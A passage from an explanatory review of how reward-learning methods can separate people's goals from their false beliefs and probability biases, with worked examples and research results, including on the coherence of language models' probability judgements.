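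rating = highest possible rating × (P1 × P2 × … × Pn)^(1/n)

Each P is the probability that the imagined robot would have taken the action that the real robot took at that step. For a two-move route with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the user gives 60 per cent of the highest rating. The learner has a prior for how much the user cares about each feature of the environment and another for what the user expects each action to do. There are too many combinations to score one by one, so the learner fits an approximation to the posterior.

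Gong and Zhang tested joint inference on simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid. Some users had "up" and "down" swapped, as described earlier, and others had all four directions wrong. Joint inference recovered the users' goals better than methods that assumed the users' beliefs were correct, which could infer the opposite of the true goal.

Ratings from many parts of the grid can help separate these explanations. Suppose a user wants the robot in the top right corner but thinks "down" moves it up. When the robot is at the bottom of the grid, the user approves of "down", as would someone who wants it to stay there. But once the robot is in the top row, this user only wants it to go right, while someone who wanted it at the bottom would still want it to go down.

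Gong and Zhang also gave real users false beliefs about a robot by changing its appearance in a coffee-fetching task, and they report that their method still recovered the users' preferences. This evidence is useful because it comes from people, but their false beliefs were about what the robot could do. A mistake about which way a robot moves affects the best action almost everywhere. A learner would have far less evidence of a mistake about a rare accident, which may affect only a few close decisions.

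### Assuming that beliefs are accurate, or nearly so

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues divide the evidence in a demonstration into two parts:

log P(data) = sum over steps of [log P(action | state, reward, belief) + log P(next state | state, action, real dynamics)]

The formula leaves out the starting position, which doesn't affect the estimates. The person's actions depend on the reward and on q, while what happens next depends on p.

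In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the person knew the true dynamics, so the learner could use the person's actions as evidence about the world. If an expert who wants to get home quickly always walks around a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross, even if the records contain no attempt to cross it.

The researchers tested this with a simulated expert on a map made from a satellite image. Moves went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time on open ground and 30 per cent in forest. The learner had to estimate the reward and 45 numbers that described the dynamics. It needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics separately, and it did better than them when the researchers transferred what it had learned to a second map. These results are good evidence that joint estimation helps a learner that doesn't know p, but not that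 it can find a false belief, because the simulated expert didn't have any.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the person's belief differ from reality but used a prior that makes large differences unlikely:

prior weight of a belief ∝ exp(λ × sum over recorded steps of log(believed probability of what happened))

A belief gets more weight if it would have predicted the recorded events well. The parameter λ sets how strongly the learner expects the person to be accurate.

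Suppose the records contain 100 walks along the cliff path and 2 slips. The prior then favours the accurate belief of 2 per cent over a false one of 20 per cent by 1.2 to 1 with λ at 0.01, by 4.6 to 1 with λ at 0.1, and by about 4 million to 1 with λ at 1. In the courier example, a learner might also give a 200-point penalty nine times the prior probability of a 2,000-point one. With λ at 0.1, it would then favour the false belief by about 2 to 1. With λ at 1, it would assign almost all the probability to the courier having an accurate belief and an extreme fear of slipping. The 10 walks don't show which value of λ is right.

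Wei and colleagues showed that a learner can be less certain of the correct goal when λ is too low. A simulated expert walked across a five-by-five grid to a corner that held the only reward, and the learner estimated how likely each square was to be the target. It gave the correct corner a probability of 21 per cent with λ at 0.001, 43 per cent at 0.5 and 41 per cent at 10. At the lowest λ, the learner also inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. An overoptimistic belief about where an action leads can explain the same behaviour as a high reward.

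The researchers also tested their two algorithms on simulated robots that run and hop, and the algorithms outperformed earlier methods in six of nine settings. But these tests measured whether a learner could copy skilled behaviour from limited data, and the researchers left biased human demonstrators to future work. They say only that the prior reduces the ambiguity "to some extent".

This prior is a bad fit for availability errors, because the people whose beliefs most need correcting are those whose beliefs depart from the records. Raising λ moves the learner back towards the usual assumption that q equals p. A prior for availability would have to describe how people go wrong. For example, it could give a higher probability to an overestimate if a colleague had recently fallen.

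### Tasks with a known goal

Reddy and colleagues split the problem into two stages. They first watch a person perform tasks with known goals and infer the belief that best explains the person's actions. They then hold that belief fixed while inferring the person's goal in a new task.

Suppose the courier enters a competition on the cliff path that deducts 1 point for each minute and 200 for each slip, and cares only about the score. If the courier still takes the valley path nine times out of 10, the learner can compare the first two rows of the earlier table. These choices are about 430,000 times as likely if the courier believes the chance of a slip is 20 per cent than if they believe it is 2 per cent. The learner can then assume that the courier holds the same belief during ordinary deliveries, and infer that they also treat a slip there as a loss of about 200 points.

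One known task may not be enough to identify what a person believes, because someone who keeps steering towards a target might believe that every action leads to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, since a belief like this will usually fail to explain the person's behaviour on the others. They also tried limiting the possible beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce. Under this limit, a user could be wrong about what a button does but could not expect it to make an impossible move.

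One test of the method used simulated users with scrambled controls in a seven-by-seven grid, where any of the 49 squares could be the target. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of known tasks grew. Beliefs were much easier to learn when the controls were scrambled the same way everywhere than when the scrambling varied. In another simulation, the user steered a moving object as if it had no inertia, and the method inferred this belief correctly.

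Reddy and colleagues' two-stage method, which infers the user's beliefs from tasks with known goals and then uses them to learn an unknown reward, recovered the reward accurately. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated the reward and the user's beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this. This comparison is direct evidence that known goals help, although it comes from one kind of simulated error. Reddy and colleagues note that their method could in principle work without known goals, but that this usually made the correct belief too difficult to learn.

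They also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, this time without deliberately introducing an error. The players often crashed, and their actions best fit a version of the game whose physics ran more slowly than the real one. The researchers then gave them an assistant that replaced each action with one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. The players' rate of successful landings was significantly higher with the assistant. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

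The improvement suggests that the inferred beliefs were useful, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the players held them. Reddy and colleagues didn't directly measure the players' beliefs. A player with slow reactions might also act as if the game were slower than it is. The assistant reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which could help such a player too. Reddy and colleagues also knew the aim of the game and didn't use the players' actions to infer an unknown reward.

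The method assumes that people hold the same belief in the known task and the new one. This is reasonable for beliefs about the physics of a game they have practised. It is less reasonable for beliefs shaped by availability, because a courier in a competition may be thinking about the score and not about a colleague's fall. The learner would then interpret the courier's ordinary choices using a belief the courier held only during the competition.

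### Learning the error itself

All of these methods specify in advance what form an error can take. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a neural network could learn the form too. Their network acts as the planner, the part of a person that turns a reward into behaviour. The learner adjusts the network until it predicts the recorded behaviour, then searches for the reward that would make the network produce the behaviour observed in a new task.

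A planner with no limits can make any goal fit any behaviour, so Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks. Each of the two versions of their method adds another assumption. In the first, the learner knows the person's goal in some tasks and trains the planner on those. In the second, the person is close to optimal, so the learner starts with a network trained to plan well and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

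The researchers wanted to include misjudged probabilities but found that the availability heuristic depends too heavily on context to transfer to their task in any obvious way. They instead simulated overconfident people, who overestimate the chance of a move's most likely result, and underconfident people, who underestimate it. All the simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Each score is the share of the greatest possible reward that a system obtained when it planned with the inferred reward function.

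| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal choices | Network assumes Boltzmann-rational choices | Network learns the bias, some goals known | Network learns the bias, no goals known | Exact planner, no bias assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 98.9% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
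| Underconfident, with random errors | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 92.1% |

Across all 12 kinds of simulated people, including some with other biases, the two versions that learned the bias averaged 89.5 and 86.4 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent when assuming Boltzmann-rational choices and 67.0 per cent when assuming optimal choices. The average for the version with no known goals fell to 2.6 per cent when its network didn't start out as a good planner, so the method relies heavily on people being nearly optimal.

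The results for misjudged probabilities are less encouraging. When the simulated person made no random errors, a model that assumed optimal choices did about as well as one that learned the bias. When the person did make random errors, the Boltzmann-rational model came close to the better of the two learning versions. The network gained little from learning that the person misjudged probabilities. Its main advantage was that it could adapt to how random the person's choices were, so an engineer didn't have to pick the right assumption in advance.

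One reason is that the error did little damage in this test. When the overconfident person made no random errors, an exact planner that ignored the bias still obtained 97.5 per cent of the possible reward. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do well in these grids just by finding the best square, which even a biased person usually reaches. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that the error in an inferred reward depends less on how wrong a belief is than on how much it changes behaviour.

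Using a neural network as the planner also lowered the reward obtained. For a simulated person with no bias and no random errors, the exact planner obtained 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while the two learning versions obtained 86.9 and 86.2 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network lost much more through imprecise planning than it gained by adapting to biases. They recommended combining data with what psychologists know about human biases. Better networks could reduce the loss, so these figures from 2019 don't show how a current system would perform.

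### Learning how people weight known probabilities

A learner has an easier problem if people know the probabilities and only weight them wrongly. Suppose a householder would lose £1,000 in a burglary and follows Prelec's weighting formula with a gamma of 0.65. The householder would pay about £67 to remove a stated 1 per cent chance of burglary and about £450 to remove a stated 50 per cent chance. A learner that ignores weighting would infer a loss of £6,700 from the first payment and £900 from the second. A learner that also infers gamma can fit both payments with a loss of £1,000 and a gamma of 0.65. It can separate the goal from the distortion because it has the stated probabilities and applies the same curve to all of them.

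Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested this approach on simulated people who compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. Each action could have many results, including a collision, and the researchers estimated their probabilities by simulating the action 50 times. Some simulated people followed expected value, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, which combines probability weighting with a tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. In one group, with settings from Tversky and Kahneman's work, a loss counted 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

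One learner assumed that people follow expected value, while the other estimated the reward and the parameters of prospect theory together. When people followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner made better choices as it received more comparisons, while the expected-value learner's error stayed higher. The expected-value learner was more accurate when people did follow expected value, because the other learner's extra parameters made its learning less efficient.

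Tung and colleagues scored a learner by how far its chosen action fell short of the one the simulated person would choose. A learner could therefore get a perfect score by copying the person's exaggerated fear of collisions. The results suggest that the learner can separate that fear from the rest of the reward, but they don't show whether correcting it leads to better decisions. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave tests with people to future work.

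Earlier researchers had used related models for other purposes. In 2017, Majumdar and colleagues published a version of inverse reinforcement learning for risk-sensitive people. In 2019, Sun and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory to model how drivers behave around each other. Tung and colleagues say the use of cumulative prospect theory for learning rewards from preferences remains underexplored.

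This approach wouldn't correct for availability bias, which can distort the judged probabilities of two equally likely events by different amounts. A learner could fit this pattern with a separate curve for each event, but then it again couldn't tell a distorted probability from an unusual goal.

### What the tests included

| Method | What separates beliefs from goals | Errors in the test |
|---|---|---|
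| Evans and colleagues | Priors; ambiguity can remain | Simulated, in made-up episodes |
| Gong and Zhang | Priors, with ratings of varied behaviour | Simulated, and planted in real users |
| Herman and colleagues | The assumption that q equals p | No false beliefs |
| Wei and colleagues | A prior that q is close to p | No false beliefs |
| Reddy and colleagues | Several tasks with known goals | Simulated, and naturally occurring in 12 players |
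| Shah and colleagues | The same bias across tasks, plus known goals or nearly optimal behaviour | Simulated |
| Tung and colleagues | Known probabilities and a shared form of weighting | Simulated |

Only the Lunar Lander study involved errors that people made on their own, and it didn't infer an unknown goal. None of these tests measured what people believed about a rare, vivid event and then tried to recover both that belief and how much they minded the event. The methods can work when their assumptions hold, but there is little evidence that they would work on errors that availability causes in real people.

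### Newer approaches

Recent research has focused on relaxing particular assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) still describes accurate beliefs about the dynamics as the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning. It studies biases in what people pay attention to, which are closer to the availability heuristic than scrambled controls are, since a courier who doesn't think of slipping acts as if it couldn't happen.

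*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. It points out that earlier methods, including those of Evans et al. and Reddy et al., assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed. This approach would suit a courier whose estimate of the danger changes with each walk, though experience can also mislead, as it does the couriers who have never slipped.

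A learner can also get more information by observing people in several environments. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that, if the dynamics of the environments differ enough, the learned reward will transfer to new environments even if the learner can't identify the reward completely. This could help a learner that knows how people think each environment works. If people have false beliefs about the environments, the differences that matter are the ones they think exist, and the learner would first have to find out what those are.

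In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person first demonstrates a task without guidance. The robot then directs their attention to features that those demonstrations left unclear, and the person gives further demonstrations. The learner assumes that the reward is the same in both sets, but allows the person's reliability on each feature to differ between them. It can then attribute a change in behaviour to attention instead of inferring a new goal.

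Researchers could adapt the same design to availability by comparing a householder's choices before and after a reminder about burst pipes. As with the burglary next door, the learner would have to assume that the reminder changes only the belief, and would need to know one of the householder's two probability estimates to work out the harm. It couldn't assume the second estimate is accurate, because the reminder might turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

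## What happens if the learner's model of the human error is wrong?

In most of the experiments described so far, the learner knew what kind of error to look for. Any model of how real people misjudge probabilities will be an approximation, so it matters how much errors in that model distort what the learner infers about people's goals. Researchers have proved both reassuring and alarming theorems about this.

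### When do small mistakes stay small?

Hong and colleagues compare a person with a model of that person by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices:

divergence = sum over actions of P(action | person) × ln[P(action | person) / P(action | model)]

The divergence is zero if the model gives every action its real probability. The householder who believes burglary has a 5 per cent chance buys a £30 lock 88 per cent of the time. A learner that knew the true harm but assumed the householder put the chance at 1 per cent would predict a purchase 12 per cent of the time, a divergence of 1.5. A model that predicted 80 per cent would have a divergence of only 0.02.

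Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as we like, whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, and whose goal the learner gets badly wrong. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest when the number matches that person's goal. The person picks 1, so the learner infers a goal near 1. But the goal is really near 0, and the person greatly overestimates the value of numbers in a tiny interval around 1. The model is almost perfect outside this interval, which can be as narrow as we like.

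Real biases are unlikely to fall exactly on the recorded actions and nowhere near them. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases. They assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the learner had the right model. They also assume log-concavity, which roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further. Then, on average over possible datasets,

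squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The number c measures how sharply a model's fit worsens as the learner moves away from the best-fitting reward. The learner may choose a wrong reward because it fits the data better under the wrong model, but the improvement in fit can't exceed the divergence. If c is large, even a small move away from the true reward would reach that limit.

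The guarantee is weakest for rare harms, because people's choices then depend very little on how bad the harm is. Ann, for example, believes the chance of a gas leak is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000. With beta at 0.1 per pound, she buys a £5 valve 62 per cent of the time, while a learner that knew her values but assumed her belief was accurate would predict 38 per cent. The divergence is 0.12, less than a tenth of the divergence for the lock. Yet a learner that made the same assumption and inferred her values from her choices would overestimate the harm of an explosion 100-fold, compared with fivefold for burglary.

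Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in a person's beliefs about the dynamics. But the multiplier includes 1/(1 − discount factor)², which is 2,500 when the discount factor is 0.98. With five actions and rewards of up to 3, as in their grid worlds, a belief that is wrong by one percentage point could produce a divergence of up to 1,500. A limit that high is almost useless for predicting how large the divergence will be in practice.

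In their experiments with the lava grids described earlier, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence, as it did when simulated people gave too little weight to the future. The results were similar in the Lunar Lander game, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from simulated players who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning to play.

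For a test with human data, the researchers trained a network to imitate 10 people playing Lunar Lander. These players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play, the learner inferred the landing pad's position more accurately. This is encouraging, but each step moved the model directly towards the correct one. Someone modelling availability might improve one part of the model and make another worse.

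### Why can a tiny error in the dynamics matter so much?

The alarming results come from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which examines what a learner can guarantee whatever the person wants. Suppose the learner uses one rule to connect rewards with behaviour, but the person follows another. The learner's rule is robust to this mismatch if every reward function it could infer from the person's behaviour is equivalent to the person's real one. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The learner's rule must also be able to explain any behaviour the person might show, and must give an equivalent reward function when there is no mismatch.

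By this standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to a wrong value of beta, which changes only the scale of the rewards. If the learner only needs to identify the best policies, the model is also robust to any behaviour in which the best actions are always the most likely, which explains the favourable verdict quoted earlier. A false belief breaks this condition because, for some goals, it makes a worse action the most likely.

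Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models are not robust to any error in the dynamics, however small. To see why, suppose that at the courier's fork the chance of a slip is 2 per cent, but two couriers believe it is 3 per cent. One is the usual courier, and the other finds an uneventful cliff walk tedious and gets an enormous thrill from slipping.

| | Usual courier | Thrill-seeker |
|---|---|---|
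| Cliff walk without a slip | −10 | −100 |
| Cliff walk with a slip | −210 | +2,700 |
| Cliff path at the believed 3% | −16 | −16 |
| Cliff path at the true 2% | −14 | −44 |
| Valley path | −30 | −30 |

Both couriers value the cliff path at −16, so they behave the same way at the fork. But the usual courier is right to prefer it, while the thrill-seeker would do better in the valley. A learner that sees only their choices must give both the same advice, so its advice will be wrong for one of them.

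A smaller error causes the same problem if the goal is more extreme. If the couriers believed the figure was 2.1 per cent, the thrill-seeker would have to value a slip about 16,000 points above an uneventful walk before the valley became the better path. The theorem covers every possible reward function, including that one. Skalse and Abate also measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. If there is any error in the dynamics, however small, the difference can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a level they describe as very large.

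Even a perfect model of the person can't guarantee that a learned reward will suit new dynamics. If the true chance of a slip were 3 per cent, neither courier would have made a mistake, and both would be right to take the cliff path. If the council then put up a handrail that prevented slips, the usual courier should stay on the cliff path, but the thrill-seeker should switch to the valley.

A wrong discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose someone gains 990 points on reaching a bridge and loses 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain and loss cancel and don't affect behaviour. With a factor of 0.98, the pair is worth 10 points, and multiplying both amounts by 1,000 would make it worth 10,000. So if a learner is slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, the reward it infers may be far from the real one.

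Skalse and Abate also prove that people with very different goals can behave almost identically, but the proof relies on people who hardly care what happens. With beta at 0.1, someone who prefers the cliff path by 0.01 points takes it about 50.02 per cent of the time, compared with about 49.98 per cent for someone with the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate accept that such weak preferences are unlikely, so this result is less worrying than the one about dynamics.

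### Which result applies?

The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues assume that the right model would identify one reward function, so the usual courier and the thrill-seeker can't both be candidates. In their experiments they went further and left only one number unknown, such as the reward at the goal. They also average over the behaviour of a person with the true reward, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward a person might have.

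Hong and colleagues bound the error in the inferred reward's parameters, but not the damage this error can do in an unknown new environment. Skalse and Abate instead judge the reward by the decisions it leads to. An inferred reward could therefore have parameters close to the true ones and still lead to the wrong decision.

For a burglary, the more optimistic assumptions seem reasonable. An engineer can assume that householders dislike burglary and that the value of money is known, leaving only the size of the harm to infer. If householders overestimate the chance of a burglary by half, that would then inflate the inferred harm by only half. Skalse and Abate argue that milder restrictions on the possible rewards leave their analysis largely unchanged, so the engineer needs strong assumptions to limit the error this way.

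Strong assumptions can also be wrong. When the engineer in the earlier courier example fixed the penalty for a slip and let only the reward for walking vary, the data identified a single but wrong answer, that the courier enjoys walking. The bound of Hong and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that the true reward is among those the learner considers.

### Can beta absorb the error?

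An engineer who doesn't know what errors people make might hope that a well-chosen beta will compensate for them. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by simulating people with known goals, estimating beta from their feedback, and then using that beta to infer unknown goals. They compared this approach with a learner that kept beta at 1 and another that knew the exact form of each bias.

Estimating beta helped when people cared too little about the future or paid too much attention to the most intense moments. But when people were optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, the learner that estimated beta did about as badly as the one with beta fixed at 1, and both did worse as the bias grew stronger. Even where estimating beta helped, the learner often did much worse than the one that knew the bias.

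In their model of optimism and pessimism, a person's belief depends on how good each outcome is:

believed probability ∝ true probability × exp(tau × value of the outcome)

A negative tau describes a pessimist. With tau at −0.0125, a 2 per cent chance of losing 200 points feels like 20 per cent, which matches the belief of the courier who fears the cliff path. But the same tau raises a 2 per cent chance of losing 50 points to only 3.7 per cent.

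Suppose an engineer estimates beta from this courier's choices, knowing the goal and assuming the courier's belief is accurate. When a slip costs 50 points, the courier takes the cliff path 86 per cent of the time, and the estimate is 0.096, close to the real value of 0.1. When a slip costs 200 points, the courier takes the cliff path only 12 per cent of the time, although it is still the better path. The Boltzmann formula always gives the better of two options at least a 50 per cent chance. The closest fit is therefore a beta of zero, which treats the courier's choices as random, so the engineer learns nothing from them.

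Simulations by Ghosal and colleagues showed the same two problems. The best value of beta varied more from goal to goal for optimists and pessimists than for short-sighted people. When the bias was strong, the Boltzmann model did not fit the behaviour well under any reward function they sampled.

If an engineer has to guess beta, a low guess is safer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone makes a suboptimal choice, the probability the model gives that choice under the true goal falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. A learner that assumes too high a beta therefore becomes confident in the wrong goal, while one that assumes too low a beta stays uncertain for longer. In their study of seven people, estimating beta improved what the learner inferred from difficult demonstrations but made little difference for easy comparisons. The sample was very small, and the study doesn't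 show how well beta would account for misjudged probabilities.

### What can a learner gain from a correct model of the bias?

A bias can make someone's goals easier to learn if the learner models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and gave the learner an exact model of each. In small random decision problems, every bias except one based on prospect theory had some setting at which behaviour revealed more about people's goals than perfectly rational behaviour did. A moderate level of optimism was the most informative.

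Biased people can reveal more about what they want than rational people can, because their behaviour sometimes depends more on it. In one of the simulated grids, a person stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

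The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever the goal, so the learner gained almost no information about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and seeing this behaviour removed about half of the learner's initial uncertainty about the goal.

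The benefit depends on having the right model. When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, suppose a learner watching the courier initially gives the correct 200-point penalty a 90 per cent chance and a 2,000-point penalty 10 per cent. If it assumes that the courier's belief is accurate, then after the 10 walks it gives the correct penalty a chance of about 1 in 50,000.

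Chan and colleagues also tested models that were only roughly right. In many cases, a learner that was given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choices. So did a learner that modelled people as short-sighted but used the wrong formula for this. These results suggest that an approximate model of availability could be useful. However, the researchers simulated each bias separately, and the learners that did well were given roughly the right kind of bias in advance. An engineer working with real people would first have to find out whether those people overestimated a risk, underestimated it or judged it correctly.

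### When is correcting better than doing nothing?

The simplest correction for a misjudged probability is to divide the inferred harm by an assumed value of q/p. Call this assumed value k. The learner then gets

corrected harm = (q/p) × true harm / k

If k equals the real q/p, the learner infers the harm correctly. But suppose it sets k to 5 for a householder whose belief is accurate. It then infers a harm of £200 from a burglary that would cost £1,000. As a result, it values a lock at £2 instead of £10 and refuses to buy one for £5.

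| Real q/p | Harm without correction | Harm after dividing by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £500 | £100 |
| 1 | £1,000 | £200 |
| 2 | £2,000 | £400 |
| 5 | £5,000 | £1,000 |
| 10 | £10,000 | £2,000 |

When q/p is 2, which answer is better depends on how we measure the error. The corrected figure is closer in pounds (£600 off instead of £1,000), but further away in proportion (2.5 times too low instead of twice too high). For values of q/p between 1 and k, the uncorrected harm is too high by a factor of q/p and the corrected harm is too low by a factor of k / (q/p). Correcting gives the smaller proportional error when

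k / (q/p) < q/p, or q/p > √k

With k at 5, the householder must overestimate the chance at least 2.24-fold before the correction helps. Measured in pounds, the condition is

1 − (q/p)/k < q/p − 1, or q/p > 2k / (k + 1)

which is 1.67 when k is 5. If q/p is above k, the correction doesn't go far enough, but it still helps by either measure.

The assumed size of the bias doesn't need to be very accurate when the bias is large. If the householder overestimates the chance fivefold, dividing the inferred harm by anything between 1 and 25 reduces its proportional error. But if the householder's belief is accurate, dividing by anything above 1 makes the inferred harm less accurate.

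A learner usually won't know which case it is in. Suppose it gives a probability of s to a fivefold overestimate and 1 − s to an accurate belief, and is equally likely to be offered a £5 lock or a £30 lock, each really worth £10. Without the correction, a fivefold overestimate leads it to buy the £30 lock and waste £20. With the correction, an accurate belief leads it to refuse the £5 lock and lose a net benefit of £5. It should therefore correct when

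20 × s > 5 × (1 − s), or s > 0.2

Whether the learner should correct for availability bias depends on what protection costs. If every lock cost £5, correcting could only do harm, because even a householder who exaggerates the risk would be right to buy one. Aggressive correction is therefore a poor choice when precautions are cheap and the harms they prevent are serious.

The direction of the error matters even more than its size. The householder overestimates the chance of burglary fivefold, so dividing the learner's inferred figure by 5 gives the right answer of £1,000. But the householder underestimates the chance of a burst pipe, so the learner already infers £500 instead of £1,000, and dividing by 5 reduces that to £100. The learner still rates a burglary as 10 times as bad as a burst pipe, and would still recommend the house with three burst pipes over the one with a single burglary.

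## Can errors be caught or reduced without inferring what each person believes?

Dividing every inferred harm by 5 helps only if people overestimate the risk by roughly that much, so the engineer has to know something about each person's belief. Without knowing this, the engineer can still check people's estimates against the rules of probability, combine many people's estimates, give less weight to suspicious labels, or change what people see before they answer. Each of these methods requires some knowledge other than the believed probability, q, and fails without it.

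### Coherence checks

A coherence check compares a person's estimates with each other, using no outside knowledge except probability theory. It catches the conjunction fallacy, for example when someone gives Linda a 10 per cent chance of being a bank teller and a 20 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller.

Repairing the mistake also makes the estimates slightly more accurate. The smallest change that makes them coherent sets both to 15 per cent. Suppose we score each estimate with the squared penalty from the earlier calibration example and add the two scores.

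| What is true of Linda | Penalty for 10% and 20% | Penalty for 15% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| A feminist bank teller | 1.450 | 1.445 |

The repaired estimates do better in all three cases. But if only 1 per cent of people like Linda are bank tellers, 15 per cent is still a poor estimate, and no coherence check will reveal that.

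A false belief can also be coherent. A householder who puts the yearly chance of burglary at 5 per cent can split it into 2 per cent during holidays and 3 per cent at other times. These numbers are consistent with the rules of probability, although the real chance is 1 per cent.

Some distortions also cancel out of the check. In Costello and Watts's noise model, where people misread each remembered instance with probability d, the average estimates of an event and its opposite add up to

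[(1 − 2d)P + d] + [(1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d] = 1

When d is 0.1, an event that makes up 2.5 per cent of someone's memories gets an average estimate of 12 per cent, and its opposite gets 88 per cent. The first average is almost five times what it should be, but the two still correctly add up to 100 per cent.

A researcher who knows d can undo the distortion:

P = (0.12 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.025

For rare events, the answer depends heavily on d. The same estimate of 12 per cent would give 4.8 per cent if d were 0.08 and 1.3 per cent if d were 0.11. If d were above 0.12, the formula would give a negative probability. The value of d matters much less for an average estimate of 60 per cent, which gives between 61 and 63 per cent for any d from 0.08 to 0.11.

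The researcher could estimate d with a different coherence check. The chance of a burglary, plus the chance of a burst pipe without a burglary, should equal the chance of at least one of the two. In the noise model, the sum of the first two estimates contains d twice and the third estimate contains it once, so the sum exceeds the third estimate by d on average. The researcher can measure this difference without knowing how common burglaries or burst pipes are. This works only if all three judgements are equally noisy, but Costello and Watts suggested that judgements about combinations of events are noisier.

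Even a perfect inversion recovers only what the person remembers, so it can't correct for unrepresentative memories. The corrected figure also estimates the true probability, p, rather than the person's belief, q. If a householder buys a lock based on an estimate of 12 per cent, the learner needs that estimate to interpret the payment and the corrected figure to decide whether the lock was worth buying.

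### Coherence in language models

An assistant may take its forecasts from a language model instead of from the people it serves, but those forecasts may be incoherent too. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that the models' judgements often broke the rules of probability theory, and that their errors resembled people's. When the researchers asked for the same judgement repeatedly, the answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that both patterns could be explained by the Bayesian sampler, the theory that people imagine a few cases and adjust towards the middle.

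Recent models pass the simplest checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them a harder one, the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and gives the source a 60 per cent chance of being careful. It gives a new claim from this source an 80 per cent chance of being true if the source is careful and 40 per cent if it isn't. The claim's overall chance should then be

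0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

If the model gives 70 per cent when asked directly, its answers are incoherent. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Potash also knew the correct probability for every question. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%), each model's own answers disagreed with one another by 0.08 and 0.12, respectively, but missed the correct probability by 0.34 and 0.38. The check therefore missed most of their error.

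The check was still useful as a warning. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly because when two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. The gap doesn't show which one, and always trusting the same route would make some models worse. Among Gemini 3.8 Flash's least coherent answers, the calculated figure was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer was closer on average.

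Potash's questions contained all the evidence needed to answer them. A model that overestimates how common homicide is, because newspapers report it often, could still give perfectly coherent answers about it.

Zhu and Yan (2025) tried to extract coherent probabilities from language models in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained a second network to compress these lists while requiring one of the compressed values to behave like a probability, so that the values for an event and its opposite add up to 1. The resulting probabilities were more coherent than those the models stated, and close to the true probabilities.

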